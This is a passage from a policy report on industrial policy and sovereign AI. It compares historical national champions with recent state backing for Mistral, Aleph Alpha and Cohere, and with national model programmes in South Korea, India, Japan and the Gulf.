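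Other recent work is less encouraging about subsidies in general. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon and ShanghaiTech found that subsidies did little for Chinese firms' productivity (*Chinese government's corporate subsidies have had little effect on firms' productivity*, 2023). *The market implications of industrial subsidies* (Millot, Rawdanowicz and colleagues, 2025), an OECD study of large manufacturers, found that subsidies raised firms' market share but not their investment or productivity. The OECD suggests that subsidised firms may be cutting prices or deterring competitors from investing. On this evidence, a champion's growing market share does not reliably show that the policy is working.

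China's shipbuilding programme had mixed results. Barwick, Kalouptsidi and Zahur (2025) studied it in *Industrial Policy Implementation*, using company records from 1998 to 2014. An earlier version, *China's Industrial Policy*, found that the programme raised China's world market share dramatically but left a fragmented industry with idle yards. Subsidies for production and investment could be justified if the goal was market share. Subsidies for setting up new yards were wasteful, and the state would have done better to favour productive yards. This is compatible with Aghion and colleagues' results, because paying firms to enter an industry is different from supporting several firms that already have to compete.

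Public research has a fairly good record. Studies described by Juhász and colleagues found that American research spending during the Second World War and on the Apollo programme brought lasting local benefits. The long-run effect of the wartime spending came entirely from the 5% of places that had been most innovative in 1930. British regional aid instead went to distressed areas, where it created jobs, but only at small firms, and did not raise productivity. Both findings suggest that a British AI programme would do best where the researchers already are, though ministers will want to spread it around the country.

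### Computers, cars and aircraft

Lane's method needs many industries, so it can't show whether rescuing one company was wise. The evidence on the British champions consists only of case histories, which are harder to interpret.

Harold Wilson's government wanted a British rival to IBM. In 1968 it arranged a merger that created International Computers Limited (ICL) and supported the company with about £17 million in grants and share purchases. ICL received another £40 million in the early 1970s for a new range of machines. Government departments bought most of their large computers from ICL without open competition. The company made respectable computers and was profitable for much of the 1970s, but it remained far smaller than IBM and had a cash crisis in 1981. Margaret Thatcher's government guaranteed £200 million of its loans. ICL came to depend on the Japanese company Fujitsu for chips,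 and Fujitsu bought 80% of it in 1990.

France had a motive closer to today's worries about AI. In the mid-1960s the American government refused to let France import powerful computers for its nuclear weapons programme, and General Electric took control of Bull, the leading French computer maker. France responded in 1966 with the Plan Calcul, which aimed to end its dependence on American computers. The state merged several smaller firms into a new champion, CII, paid for its research and steered public orders to it. CII joined Siemens and Philips in a European alliance in 1973, but France withdrew two years later and merged CII with Honeywell-Bull, which was partly American. The champion therefore had an American partner less than ten years after the plan began. The state nationalised the merged company in 1982 and had to rescue it again in the 1990s.

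Wilson's government also encouraged the 1968 merger that created British Leyland. The company had about 40% of the British car market, but it also had too many models and factories, and terrible industrial relations. When it ran out of money, the state took it over in 1975 to save jobs and exports. Thatcher disliked the policy but approved another £990 million in 1981. By the time ministers sold the company to British Aerospace for £150 million in 1988, taxpayers had put in roughly £3 billion and the company's market share had fallen to about 15%. The last large part of the business, MG Rover, collapsed in 2005.

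Concorde was a technical success but a commercial failure. Britain and France agreed in 1962 to build a supersonic airliner, for national prestige and to get ahead of the Americans. Harold Wilson's government wanted to cancel the project in 1964, but the treaty had no exit clause and the government's lawyers warned that France could sue. The two countries expected development to cost about £150 million to £170 million, and it cost over £1 billion. Airlines took out more than 70 options to buy the aircraft, but Pan Am and TWA gave up theirs in 1973 and others followed. Only 14 aircraft went into service, all with the British and French state airlines.

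Rolls-Royce is evidence against the view that states should never rescue a failing company. It had promised the American manufacturer Lockheed a new engine, the RB211, at a fixed price. Development costs more than doubled, and the company went bankrupt in February 1971 despite about £47 million of initial state aid. Edward Heath's government had said it wouldn't help "lame ducks", but it nationalised Rolls-Royce to protect the supply of military engines and Britain's place in aerospace. The state spent hundreds of millions of pounds more and sold the company in 1987 for about £1.36 billion. Its current engines for large airliners descend from the RB211.

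Airbus took longer to succeed than its present position suggests. European governments wanted an aircraft industry that could survive American competition, so they lent Airbus's partner companies money to develop each new model and recovered it through a charge on every plane sold. This arrangement was called launch aid. According to Baldwin and Krugman, European aircraft policy first had some commercial success in the late 1970s, when Airbus began to win a significant market share. Germany also gave its Airbus partner an exchange-rate guarantee, which Klepper says was due to pay about 240 million Deutschmarks in 1990.

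Britain helped plan the first Airbus, dropped out in 1969 because ministers doubted it would sell, and rejoined ten years later. Hawker Siddeley, a private British firm, kept the work on the wings. The state later lent £250 million for the A320 and got back more than it lent. It did much less well on the £530 million it lent for the A380. Airbus stopped making the A380 in 2021 after delivering 251, far fewer than it had planned.

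The United States challenged the subsidies, and both sides imposed tariffs. They reached a truce after 17 years, and Britain signed an almost identical agreement with the United States two days after the EU did, according to Pearson's *Truce between Boeing and Airbus*. Boeing kept producing throughout, which in Krugman's example would be the outcome where Europe loses 5. A defence of Airbus therefore has to rest on benefits the example leaves out, such as lower prices for European airlines and the skills that aircraft makers pass on to other firms. Fairchild and McGuire (2011), in *The Airbus-Boeing Dispute*, weigh such benefits against the harm that launch aid does to competition, and find that either can be larger.

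### Why some champions succeeded

The successful champions had to sell to customers who could easily have bought elsewhere. Korean firms exported, Airbus had to persuade American airlines, and Rolls-Royce sold engines to American aircraft makers. ICL and CII could rely on their own governments as customers, and Concorde sold only to state-owned airlines. Export sales give officials information they can't get from the company itself, and companies find it harder to lobby foreign customers than their own ministers.

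Competition seems to matter as well, though the British cases can't prove it. ICL and British Leyland both came from mergers that removed domestic rivals in the hope that size would make the survivor competitive. The results from Aghion and colleagues suggest that removing those rivals was a mistake. Airbus had no European rival of similar size, but it faced Boeing and McDonnell Douglas in every sale, which may have had the same effect as competition from a European rival.

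States also need to be willing to stop supporting failing firms. Juhász and colleagues argue that a government doesn't have to pick winners consistently if it can "let losers go". The US Department of Energy backed both Tesla and Solyndra, a solar company that failed. One success on Tesla's scale can pay for many failures, but the government kept supporting Solyndra long after its prospects had gone. Korea is a weaker example of this discipline than people sometimes suggest, since Park's assassination in 1979 ended its industrial drive.

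A strict rule against rescues would have closed Rolls-Royce in 1971, and Britain was wrong to withdraw from Airbus in 1969. The difference between Rolls-Royce and British Leyland was probably that airlines wanted Rolls-Royce's engine, which the company had agreed to sell at a ruinous price, while car buyers were turning to other manufacturers. Ministers could have seen that difference at the time. They also let Rolls-Royce's shareholders lose their money, so the rescue didn't reward the people who had taken the risk.

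### How far this applies to AI

Evidence from manufacturing applies best to the physical parts of the AI stack. Data centres and chip companies resemble Korea's steel and electronics plants in that they need a lot of capital, last for years, and supply other industries. Frontier models, however, go out of date quickly. Airbus needed about a decade to win a significant market share, and its early designs were still selling then. This is a problem for any proposal to build an "Airbus for AI", because a frontier developer that took as long to catch up would have to pay for perhaps ten generations of models first.

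Korea was also catching up with technology that others had mastered, and it borrowed parts of its plan from Japan. A British developer could likewise follow the leaders, since copying a known result is much cheaper than discovering it. But a model that stays a year behind the frontier is of limited use for the economic and security purposes Clifford had in mind. If Britain wants to be at the frontier, the better comparisons are Concorde and the RB211, whose engineers didn't know at the start what the work would cost.

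AI does make it easier to tell early whether the policy is working. Officials waited years to learn whether airlines would buy Concorde, but they can compare a new model with its rivals within weeks and see within months whether foreign companies pay to use it. Ministers could tie each stage of funding to those results, but they would still have to refuse the money when the results were bad, which ministers found very hard with British Leyland.

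## How have France, Germany and Canada backed private AI developers?

France, Germany and Canada have each treated one private company as their best hope in AI. France has Mistral, Germany has Aleph Alpha and Canada has Cohere. By late 2026 investors valued Mistral and Cohere at more than $20 billion each, and Cohere had agreed to absorb Aleph Alpha. None of the three companies makes models as good as the best American ones. The three countries look more successful if they wanted a supplier under friendly control than if they wanted a company at the frontier.

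### France and Mistral

Arthur Mensch, who had worked at DeepMind, founded Mistral in Paris in April 2023 with Guillaume Lample and Timothée Lacroix, two researchers from Meta. Within weeks they raised €105 million in a round led by Lightspeed, an American venture capital firm. France's state investment bank, Bpifrance, was one of many smaller investors. Another American firm, Andreessen Horowitz, led a €385 million round that December.

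In September 2025 ASML, the Dutch maker of the world's most advanced chipmaking machines, paid €1.3 billion for about 11% of Mistral in a round that valued the company at €11.7 billion. A year later Mistral raised another €3 billion at a valuation of more than €21 billion, according to Mistral AI's *Making sovereign, open-weight AI the technology frontier*. Samsung led the round, and the co-leads included the Scaleup Europe Fund, which *Mistral raises €3bn at a €21bn valuation* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes as the European Commission's. Luxembourg invested for the first time and Bpifrance took part again, but the announcement doesn't give the size of any public investor's share.

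The French state has supported Mistral more through publicity and contracts than with cash. In February 2025 President Macron urged television viewers to download Mistral's chatbot instead of ChatGPT. In January 2026 the defence ministry announced a framework agreement that lets the armed forces and several public research bodies use Mistral's models on French-controlled infrastructure. France had also lobbied in Brussels for lighter rules on developers like Mistral. The state investment bank Bpifrance is working with Nvidia and the Abu Dhabi fund MGX on a plan for a large AI campus near Paris.

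In return, France has a defence supplier whose models it can run without an American company's permission. It hasn't announced a golden share or any conditions on jobs. It may not need a golden share to prevent a sale, since French law already lets ministers block non-European takeovers in sensitive technologies, including AI.

Mistral's early models were impressive for such a small company. In December 2023 its Mixtral model matched or beat GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT, on most standard tests. But OpenAI had released GPT-4 nine months earlier, and Mistral has never closed that gap. At its release in December 2025, Mistral Large 3 ranked sixth among open-weight models on LMArena, a leaderboard where people vote between anonymous answers.

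Mensch said in February 2026 that Mistral's annualised revenue (current sales scaled up to a full year) had passed $400 million, up from $20 million a year earlier. The company now sells computing power as well as models, and in March 2026 it borrowed $830 million to equip a data centre south of Paris with 13,800 Nvidia chips.

### Germany and Aleph Alpha

Jonas Andrulis, a former Apple manager, and Samuel Weinbach founded Aleph Alpha in Heidelberg in 2019, four years before Mistral. Aleph Alpha became Germany's national hope in November 2023, when it announced more than $500 million in new funding and Robert Habeck, then economics minister, publicly celebrated the deal. The main backers were German companies, including Bosch, SAP and the Schwarz Group, which owns the supermarket chain Lidl.

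Most of this was research funding and expected orders, and much less of it was investment than the headline suggested. *Cohere and Aleph Alpha agree to merge in reported $20B deal* (Deutscher, 2026) puts the total venture capital Aleph Alpha raised at about $126 million. Mistral raised more than that in its first round and a quarter of its second combined.

German governments mostly offered endorsement and small contracts. The state of Baden-Württemberg worked with Aleph Alpha on F13, an assistant that summarises and drafts documents for civil servants. The state was a useful reference customer but didn't bring in much money. Aleph Alpha's 2023 revenue was under €1 million, according to CFi.CN's *Cohere合并Aleph Alpha角逐企业安全可信AI市场* (2026), a Chinese financial news report.

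Aleph Alpha's models were already well behind. In early 2023 the company presented its largest model as a match for GPT-3, which OpenAI had released in 2020. By September 2024 Andrulis had concluded that having a European language model wasn't enough of a business, and the company turned to software that helps organisations use AI models from any developer. It still trains some models of its own, including Kolibri, a specialised language model for public administration and industry that it presented in October 2026 (Pforzheimer-Zeitung, *Aleph Alpha*, 2026).

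In April 2026, Cohere and Aleph Alpha announced that they planned to combine, and they signed the agreement on 16 September. The companies call it a merger, but BetaKit's *Cohere reaches terms with German peer Aleph Alpha* (2026) cites a source familiar with the deal who said Cohere was buying Aleph Alpha, the smaller company. The combined company will keep Cohere's name and have headquarters in Toronto and Berlin, with a research centre in Heidelberg. The companies expected to complete the deal by the end of the year if regulators approved it.

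In November 2026 the German government confirmed that it would take a stake in Cohere for one symbolic euro (Knauth, 2026, *Deutsch-kanadische Kooperation*). The stake carries extensive special rights, which the digital ministry says include guarantees about how the company is run. The ministry also says Cohere has committed to protect jobs, research and investment in Germany. The government is considering a larger stake.

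Germany got these rights for a euro probably because it had something else to offer. Its foreign investment rules let ministers examine a non-European company's purchase of a German AI developer, and Cohere wants German public bodies as customers. The US government got its golden share in US Steel in a similar way, because Nippon Steel needed its consent to buy the company. But Germany has protected some jobs and research at a company based partly in Canada, which is much less than the independent German developer Habeck was celebrating.

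### Canada and Cohere

Three former University of Toronto students, Aidan Gomez, Nick Frosst and Ivan Zhang, founded Cohere in 2019. As an intern at Google, Gomez had co-written the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer, the design behind today's language models. Cohere sells mainly to businesses and governments rather than consumers. Customers can run its models on their own servers, so a bank doesn't have to send its records to another company.

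Canada's federal government began by promising Cohere up to C$240 million in December 2024 to buy computing power in a new Canadian data centre. In August 2025 it signed a memorandum with the company on using AI in the public service. That autumn the industry minister, Mélanie Joly, said, "We will build Cohere, and we will make it a Canadian champion" (quoted in BetaKit's *Why Canada's Cohere stake has struck a nerve*, 2026).

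On 29 October 2026 Mark Carney, the prime minister, announced an equity investment of up to C$1.6 billion, which is considerably more than Britain gave its entire Sovereign AI Fund. BetaKit says it is probably the federal government's largest equity investment in a single private technology company. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Canada announces landmark investment in Cohere to scale secure, sovereign AI* (2026) lists what Cohere promised in return:

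- at least 1,000 new technical jobs in Canada by 2030
- at least C$1.7 billion of additional computing infrastructure in Canada by 2030
- continued Canadian incorporation and a Canadian headquarters
- research partnerships in Canada and openings for students and recent graduates
- continued work with the Canadian AI Safety Institute.

The government will pay in stages and require regular progress reports, which is sensible, but the announcement doesn't say what happens if Cohere falls short. Venture investors told BetaKit they had questions about the milestones and the government's control over the company. The jobs target is ambitious for a business that will have just over 1,000 employees after the merger. The headquarters promise is easier to keep, because Cohere can have a second headquarters in Berlin without breaking it.

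Canada's money is part of a much larger round. *‘Frontier fatalism’: Cohere Series E targets C$7bn at a C$35.7bn value* (Dina, 2026) reports that Cohere hopes to raise up to C$7 billion. If it does, and Canada pays the full C$1.6 billion, the government will supply 23% of the round but own about 4.5% of the company. The Schwarz Group leads the round, and Nvidia and Bell Canada's investment arm are also taking part. *Canadian taxpayers now own a part of Cohere AI* (Trinh, 2026) reports that Cohere already had more than 60 investors.

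Cohere's annual recurring revenue, the yearly value of its current subscriptions, was about $240 million at the end of 2025, and Dina reports growth of more than 165% in the year to September 2026. The number of customers rose twentyfold to 300 over a year. If the two periods are roughly the same, average revenue per customer fell by almost 90%, so either most of the new customers are small or Cohere has changed what it counts as a customer.

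Cohere's models have been competitive at times, particularly for their size. In April 2024 Command R+ reached sixth place on the LMArena leaderboard, above some versions of GPT-4. A year later Cohere was promoting Command A mainly for its efficiency, since it could run on two chips. Many businesses want an efficient model, but Command A wasn't an attempt to build the most capable one in the world. The Prime Minister of Canada's announcement says the new money will let Cohere develop "far more advanced models", which suggests that the current ones fall short.

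Cohere also built up a research office in London under Phil Blunsom, an Oxford professor who had worked at DeepMind, and signed a non-binding memorandum with the British government in June 2025. But Canada and Germany both obtained commitments tied to a shareholding, so London is at a disadvantage if Cohere has to choose where to put new researchers.

### The three companies compared

| | Mistral | Aleph Alpha | Cohere |
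|---|---|---|---|
| Founded | Paris, 2023 | Heidelberg, 2019 | Toronto, 2019 |
| Main state support | Bpifrance investment from 2023; defence agreement announced January 2026 | Federal endorsement and regional government work, 2023 | Up to C$240 million for compute, December 2024; up to C$1.6 billion of equity, October 2026 |
| What the state got | A defence supplier; no announced special rights | Special rights in Cohere for €1, confirmed November 2026 | About 4.5% of the company if the round fills; promises on jobs, compute and headquarters |
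| Latest large funding | €3 billion, September 2026 | Over $500 million announced in November 2023, mostly not equity | Up to C$7 billion, October 2026 |
| Valuation | Over €21 billion, September 2026 | No recent separate figure | C$35.7 billion if the round fills, October 2026 |
| Revenue | Over $400 million annualised, February 2026 | Under €1 million, 2023 | About $240 million annual recurring, end of 2025 |
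| Position in late 2026 | Independent | Merging into Cohere | Independent, with Canada and Germany taking stakes |

The companies' valuations reflect investors' expectations more than the quality of their models. Gomez told reporters in October that Canada now had the largest AI company outside the United States and China. By valuation, this was narrowly true. BetaKit converts Mistral's €21 billion valuation to C$33.7 billion, about 6% less than Cohere's.

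### Did government demand matter?

Government orders were too small to pay for frontier training in any of these countries. If a government bought an AI assistant for a million civil servants at €20 a month each, that very large order would bring in €240 million a year, or 8% of what Mistral raised in September 2026. The supplier would have to spend some of that on running the service.

Germany is the clearest case. Aleph Alpha had ministers' attention, a sympathetic regional government and a product designed for public administration, yet it sold almost nothing in 2023. Officials were willing to run trials but didn't place orders on the scale a developer needs. The company's models were also weak, so it is hard to know how much a more determined public buyer would have helped.

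Most of Mistral's and Cohere's prominent customers are in private industry. Mistral names Airbus, ASML and HSBC among more than 125 large companies it works with. Cohere's customers include the banks RBC and TD, the Japanese technology company Fujitsu and the German submarine maker TKMS. Governments may have helped indirectly, because a bank is probably more comfortable buying from a company that its country's defence ministry trusts. This effect is difficult to measure, and Mistral was already growing fast before the French defence agreement.

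State equity also came late. Private investors had valued Cohere at $7 billion a year before Canada offered it C$1.6 billion, and they were preparing to invest more. The Canadian money makes the round larger and might have kept the company more firmly in Canada, but Cohere would very likely have survived without it. Canada's earlier C$240 million for compute is more likely to have made a difference, since Cohere was smaller then and needed chips.

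### Foreign capital, chips and cloud services

All three companies wanted to reduce their customers' dependence on foreign technology, and Mistral and Cohere took a lot of foreign money to do it. Foreign investment doesn't necessarily defeat that aim. Samsung and ASML hold minority stakes in Mistral and can't order it to stop serving the French army. Neither is American or Chinese, so a dispute with Washington wouldn't automatically set them against France.

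Mistral will eventually have to list its shares or find a buyer, because venture funds usually have to return cash to their own backers after about ten years. French ministers can block a bad sale but can't make investors fund the next model. National ownership doesn't reliably prevent a foreign sale either. Aleph Alpha had mostly German backers, but the Schwarz Group supported its sale to a Canadian company with a promise of €500 million.

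Chips are a more serious dependency. The Oxford researchers distinguish three levels of compute sovereignty: where a site is, who controls it and who supplies its chips. Mistral's site near Paris does well on the first two because it is on French territory and under French control, but its chips come from Nvidia. If the United States stopped exporting chips to France, Mistral could keep serving customers with the chips it had, but within a year or two it would struggle to train competitive new models.

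Canada's first award to Cohere achieved less independence than that. Cohere used it for computing power at an Ontario data centre run by CoreWeave, an American cloud company. The government called this sovereign compute, but by the Oxford group's definitions it is sovereign only in its location.

The merger would give Cohere an alternative to the American cloud company for at least part of its business. CFi.CN reports that the Schwarz Group will supply computing power through its cloud business, StackIT, and is building a German data centre with room for 100,000 AI chips. The chips will probably still be American. The merger also makes Cohere depend on one German retailer, Schwarz, as both a leading investor and a major supplier, which could be awkward if Cohere wants to buy computing power elsewhere.

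Some of the public money goes abroad. Cohere has promised to spend C$1.7 billion on Canadian computing infrastructure, slightly more than the government's whole investment. Chips are usually the largest cost of an AI data centre, so much of that spending is likely to go to Nvidia, which is also a Cohere shareholder.

### Is a good supplier enough?

The case for these policies is that most customers don't need the best model. A bank checking loan documents needs a model that is accurate enough, runs on its own machines and will stay available if governments fall out. BetaKit argues that Mistral and Cohere attract customers who don't want an AI provider governed by the United States or China. Revenue from those customers also pays for engineers who can train large models, whom a country can't quickly replace in a crisis.

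I think this case is strong for routine work in government and regulated industry. It is weaker for defence against cyberattacks, where the attacker may be using the best model available, and for scientific research, where a better model can solve problems that a cheaper one can't. When Anthropic had to suspend its two newest models in June 2026, neither Mistral nor Cohere had a comparable substitute.

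The companies and their political supporters also promised a developer that could compete globally, as well as good supply. Gomez told the September conference that he and Aleph Alpha were creating a champion "at the frontier on the world stage", and Weinbach said the merged company could be a true rival to OpenAI and Anthropic. Germany's digital minister, Karsten Wildberger, predicted a global AI champion. But Mistral has raised only about €5.8 billion in total, including some debt, which is less than 3% of what OpenAI and Anthropic had raised between them by April 2026. Better engineering can make up for some of that difference, but Mistral would need it to make up for nearly all of the difference to compete with them.

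Carney himself was more careful, promising mainly secure AI that gives Canadians more choice and control over their data. Cohere can provide that without leading the world. If that is the aim, though, Canada asked for some of the wrong things. Its published conditions cover jobs, buildings and a headquarters, but they don't guarantee supply to public services in a crisis or require Cohere to move its computing off American clouds.

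## How have other states run contests or built public models?

To get domestic AI models without relying on one chosen private company, South Korea held an elimination contest, India and Japan subsidised many developers at once, and Switzerland and the Gulf states had public institutions train the models. China named a "national team" of companies in 2017, but its most famous developer, DeepSeek, was not among them.

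By August 2026, the most capable model from any of these programmes outside China was Motif 3, made by a South Korean start-up with fewer than 30 staff. It also outranked the models of Mistral and Cohere. The South Korean government eliminated the start-up from the contest that month.

### Five teams and a moving target

South Korea announced its contest in June 2025. The goal was a domestic model that performed at least 95% as well as the best models released anywhere in the previous six months, according to the Korean news report *정부, 4.7조 '프론티어 AI' 12월 공모…내년 2월 출자 대상 뽑는다* (이, 2026). Fifteen consortia applied. In August the science ministry chose five, led by Naver Cloud, LG AI Research, SK Telecom, the start-up Upstage, and NC AI, an offshoot of a games company. It planned to drop one team roughly every six months until two remained at the end of 2026, and then to support those two through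 2027.

*Korea's Trillion-Dollar Sovereign AI Investment* (Kan, Wang and Patel, 2026) describes what the teams received in the first round. The government rented the equivalent of about 3,000 Nvidia H100 chips from SK Telecom and Naver and lent them to the other three teams. It spent about $45 million on data, mostly books, news articles and broadcasts that all the teams shared, and gave each team about $2 million to buy more. It also offered each team about $1.4 million to recruit researchers from abroad, but only Upstage took the money. The whole contest has a budget of about $350 million, less than a third of what Canada has promised Cohere alone.

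Judges awarded up to 40 points for benchmarks, 35 for an expert review and 25 for user testing. Digital Today reports that 13 international benchmarks accounted for half of the benchmark points in the first round. The rest came from a Korean public agency's tests and from comparisons with the foreign model each team had chosen as its target. Asiae's *Fate Determined by Originality Criteria* (2026) reports that LG led in January 2026 with 90.2 points out of 100, against an average of 79.7. NC AI came last and left the contest. Naver scored well enough to continue, but the ministry disqualified it for reusing parts of a Chinese model.

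### What counted as built from scratch

A model's architecture is its design, including how many layers it has and how they connect. Its weights are the parameters that training produces. Copying a published architecture costs little, and copying weights saves a developer most of the cost of training. The ministry allowed teams to use foreign architectures and open-source code, but they had to start from fresh weights and do all the training themselves.

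To process images and sound as well as text, Naver's model used encoders, which are separate neural networks that turn a picture or recording into numbers the language model can use. Naver had taken the encoders, including their weights, from Alibaba's Qwen models. The company argued that they were a minor part of the system and that it had its own encoders to replace them.

Ryu Je-myung, the vice minister in charge, told reporters that Naver hadn't asked about this in advance and that the guidelines had included examples. Kan and colleagues think the rules on open-source components were unclear until after the teams had submitted their models. After the result, the ministry promised more detailed guidelines, which suggests that Kan and colleagues are at least partly right.

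Upstage had faced a more serious accusation two weeks earlier, on 1 January. Seok-hyun Ko, the head of another AI start-up, alleged that Upstage's Solar Open 100B was derived from a model by the Chinese developer Zhipu. Asiae's *Upstage AI Plagiarism Controversy Settled* says that Ko had found a 96.8% similarity in some layer-normalisation parameters, which rescale the signals passing through the network. This was weak evidence, because developers usually set these parameters to 1 before training and training often changes them only slightly, so unrelated models can have very similar values.

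Upstage held a public session the next day and showed its training logs and checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved during training. The ministry had said it would recognise a model as built from scratch if such records confirmed that the weights began as random numbers, according to Newsspace (2026). This is a good test because faking a complete training record is much harder than explaining away a resemblance to another model.

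The rule protects sovereignty less than it seems to. Alibaba can't withdraw an encoder that Naver has already downloaded, and Naver could have trained a replacement if a later version came with a worse licence. Yet the contest ran on Nvidia chips, which the United States could stop selling to South Korea. The rule does test whether a team knows how to train every part of a model, which would matter if foreign developers stopped publishing their models.

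### How the contest lost its best model

The disqualification left a spare place, which the ministry gave to Motif Technologies in February 2026. Motif had spun out of another Korean software company a year earlier and had raised only $17 million. The four teams then submitted new models. The ministry had Artificial Analysis, an independent testing company, score them on its index, which combines tests of reasoning, coding, knowledge and practical work. *Second Round of Dokpamo* (Han and Kim, 2026) gives the scores and the models' sizes.

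| Team | Model | Parameters | Index score, August 2026 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Motif | Motif 3 | 314 billion | 47 | Out |
| Upstage | Solar Open 2 | 250 billion | 37 | Through |
| SK Telecom | A.X K2 | 688 billion | 35 | Through |
| LG AI Research | K-EXAONE 2.0 | 750 billion | 31 | Through |

The ministry said that Motif 3 ranked tenth in the world and first among models from outside the United States and China (Lee, 2026, *LG AI Research, SK Telecom, Upstage survive next cut*). Kan and colleagues note that a gap of ten points on the index has almost always meant a step change in what a model can do. LG had the lowest index score of the four, though it had the best results in January on a different set of benchmarks.

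Motif nevertheless finished last overall with 65.8 points, made up of 24.6 for benchmarks, 27.1 from the experts and 14.1 from the users. The ministry's published averages imply that the other three teams averaged about 69.9.

Part of the explanation is how the ministry scored the index. It was worth 25 points, and the ministry divided each model's score by four, so Motif's 16-point lead over LG became a lead of 4. Even the tenth-best model in the world scored only 47 out of 100, so most of the scale was out of the teams' reach. If the ministry had instead given the best of the four models all 25 points and scaled the others against it, Motif would have trailed the other teams' average by about half a point instead of about four, and would probably have overtaken at least one of them.

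Ryu said Motif had outstanding technology but did less well on usability and practical application. SK Telecom already had large commercial deployments, and Upstage had links with the web portal Daum and a Korean chip company. These are reasonable criteria if the state wants hospitals and ministries to use the model. But the contest's stated goal was a level of performance, and 60 of the 100 points depended on human judgement.

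Kan and colleagues add that the user tests weren't blind, so testers may have favoured famous companies. They also heard that some of the experts feared foreign investors would take Motif's technology abroad, which is an odd objection because the contest required every team to publish its technology.

Artificial Analysis checked Motif's model at the ministry's request and found no evidence of systematic memorisation or overfitting, according to 안 (2026), in *'국가대표 AI' 3개팀 GPU 지원에 1200억…정부 "모델 고도화 뒷받침"*. This weakens another possible defence, that Motif had trained its model to do well on the tests.

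Motif's result shows that a good model can be cheap. Kan and colleagues estimate that the compute for Motif 3, including experiments, cost about $15 million at current prices, while ai@cam put the cost of an advanced model above £1 billion. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because the $15 million excludes salaries and data, and Motif could learn from methods that richer developers had published. Still, a country that wants a strong open-weight model, rather than the best model in the world, can afford several attempts.

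The low cost is partly due to a design called mixture of experts, in which the model uses only some of its parameters at a time. Upstage's technical description, *Solar Open 2*, says the model contains 320 specialised sub-networks and selects eight of them for each fragment of text, plus one that always runs. The model therefore uses about 15 billion of its 250 billion parameters for each fragment. Training took 2 million GPU hours, twice the maximum that Britain offers a start-up.

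State support probably made a real difference to Motif. The company had 768 Nvidia B200 chips, the same number the government was lending each team in the first half of 2026. LG and SK Telecom had trained language models before ChatGPT existed and could have paid for more chips themselves.

### A bigger project before the first one ends

The ministry was already doubting its own design when it announced the August results. Ryu said that global competition had entered a different phase in April, when Anthropic previewed Claude Mythos. In October he announced a separate frontier project with 4.7 trillion won ($3.5 billion) of public money, ten times the contest's whole budget. *Korea to launch $3.5 bil. frontier AI project next year* (Nam, 2026) reports that 3.9 trillion won should pay for 10,000 of Nvidia's Vera Rubin chips and 800 billion won for data. The state will buy equity instead of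 giving grants, and private investors will also have to contribute.

Ryu called parity with the richest American companies an unrealistic aim, but he thought South Korea could get close to the best Chinese open-weight models. That seems fair, given what Motif did with 768 chips.

The ministry first considered giving this work to the contest's two finalists. The science minister, Bae Kyung-hoon, told parliament on 23 October that the ministry changed the plan because raising a company's allocation from about 1,000 chips to more than 10,000 could look like favouritism (서, 2026, *배경훈 "프론티어 AI, 대통령 지시 아냐…SPC 설립도 미확정"*). Companies outside the contest can now also apply, so Motif may get another chance.

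The change also makes winning the contest worth less. Each finalist should still get 1,000 chips through 2027, but may have to compete with a Korean rival that has ten times as many. *Korea's 2-track AI strategy casts uncertainty over sovereign model project* (Lee, 2026) cites Lee Seong-yeob, a professor at Korea University, who said companies and public bodies would probably use the frontier model once it existed. Bae answers that industry also needs cheaper and more specialised models. He is right, but the teams originally entered the contest to build something else.

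Han Dong-hoon, an independent lawmaker, rejected the claim that the world had changed unexpectedly. He wrote that American and Chinese AI was already advancing when the contest began: "What was lacking was our strategy" (quoted in Nam (2026), *Korea's national AI model project adrift as government questions own blueprint*). The original target supports Han's criticism, since anyone who defines a goal by the best models of the previous six months expects the best models to keep improving.

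As of early December 2026, LG, SK Telecom and Upstage are in the third round. Each has about 1,000 B200 chips, which the government rented for six months at around 40 billion won per team. The round runs until the end of January, and the ministry expects to name the two finalists in mid-February. On 2 December parliament passed a 2027 budget that includes 4.6 trillion won to start work on the top-tier model, according to 김 (2026), in *AI에 9.4조원 쏟는 정부…업계 "국산 AI 구매·활용도 중요"*. The ministry hasn't decided whether to invest in an existing company or set up a new one with several partners, but South Korea may end up with a single champion either way.

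### India and Japan support many developers

India subsidises compute for a wide range of users. The IndiaAI Mission, which the government approved in March 2024, has a budget of 10,372 crore rupees (about $1.25 billion) over five years, and compute takes the largest share. Private cloud companies supply the chips, and the state pays part of the rent for approved start-ups, researchers and public bodies. By late 2025 the scheme offered about 38,000 chips at an average of roughly 65 rupees (less than a dollar) an hour each.

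The government also picks developers for larger awards. In April 2025 it chose Sarvam AI, a start-up in Bengaluru, to build a sovereign language model and promised it 4,096 H100 chips for six months. By September it had added 11 more developers, including a consortium led by the Indian Institute of Technology Bombay.

Sarvam presented models with 30 billion and 105 billion parameters in February 2026, both focused on Indian languages, which large foreign developers have often served badly. It compared the larger one with DeepSeek's R1, a Chinese model then a year old. India promised Sarvam more than five times as many chips as Motif had, though of an older type, so the number of chips doesn't decide the result.

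Japan's programme, GENIAC, started in February 2024. The economy ministry pays much of the compute bill for projects lasting about six months, then invites new applications. It supported ten organisations in the first round and about twice as many in each of the next two, including start-ups such as Sakana AI, large companies and universities. A developer that does badly may not win a place in the next round, but there is no televised ranking or public elimination.

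One of the larger models to come out of GENIAC was LLM-jp-3, a 172-billion-parameter model from Japan's National Institute of Informatics. In December 2024 it beat GPT-3.5, then two years old, on Japanese-language tests. Many of the other projects built small or specialised models, so GENIAC has probably done more to train people than to catch up with the frontier.

Japan has since moved towards concentrating its support, as South Korea has. In December 2025, Japanese newspapers reported a plan to give a new company about 1 trillion yen in support over five years, with SoftBank and the AI developer Preferred Networks among those taking part.

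### State laboratories in the Gulf

The United Arab Emirates had an early success with the Technology Innovation Institute, a laboratory owned by the Abu Dhabi government. In September 2023 the institute released Falcon 180B, which had 180 billion parameters and took about 7 million GPU hours to train. The model was among the best open-weight models at the time. On common tests it scored between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which OpenAI had released six months earlier.

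The institute didn't keep up that pace, and its later Falcon models were much smaller. The largest version of Falcon-H1, from 2025, has 34 billion parameters. These models are efficient, but the institute had stopped trying to match the largest models. A laboratory with a rich patron can start quickly because it doesn't need to find customers, but this also means that no customers are pressing it to keep up.

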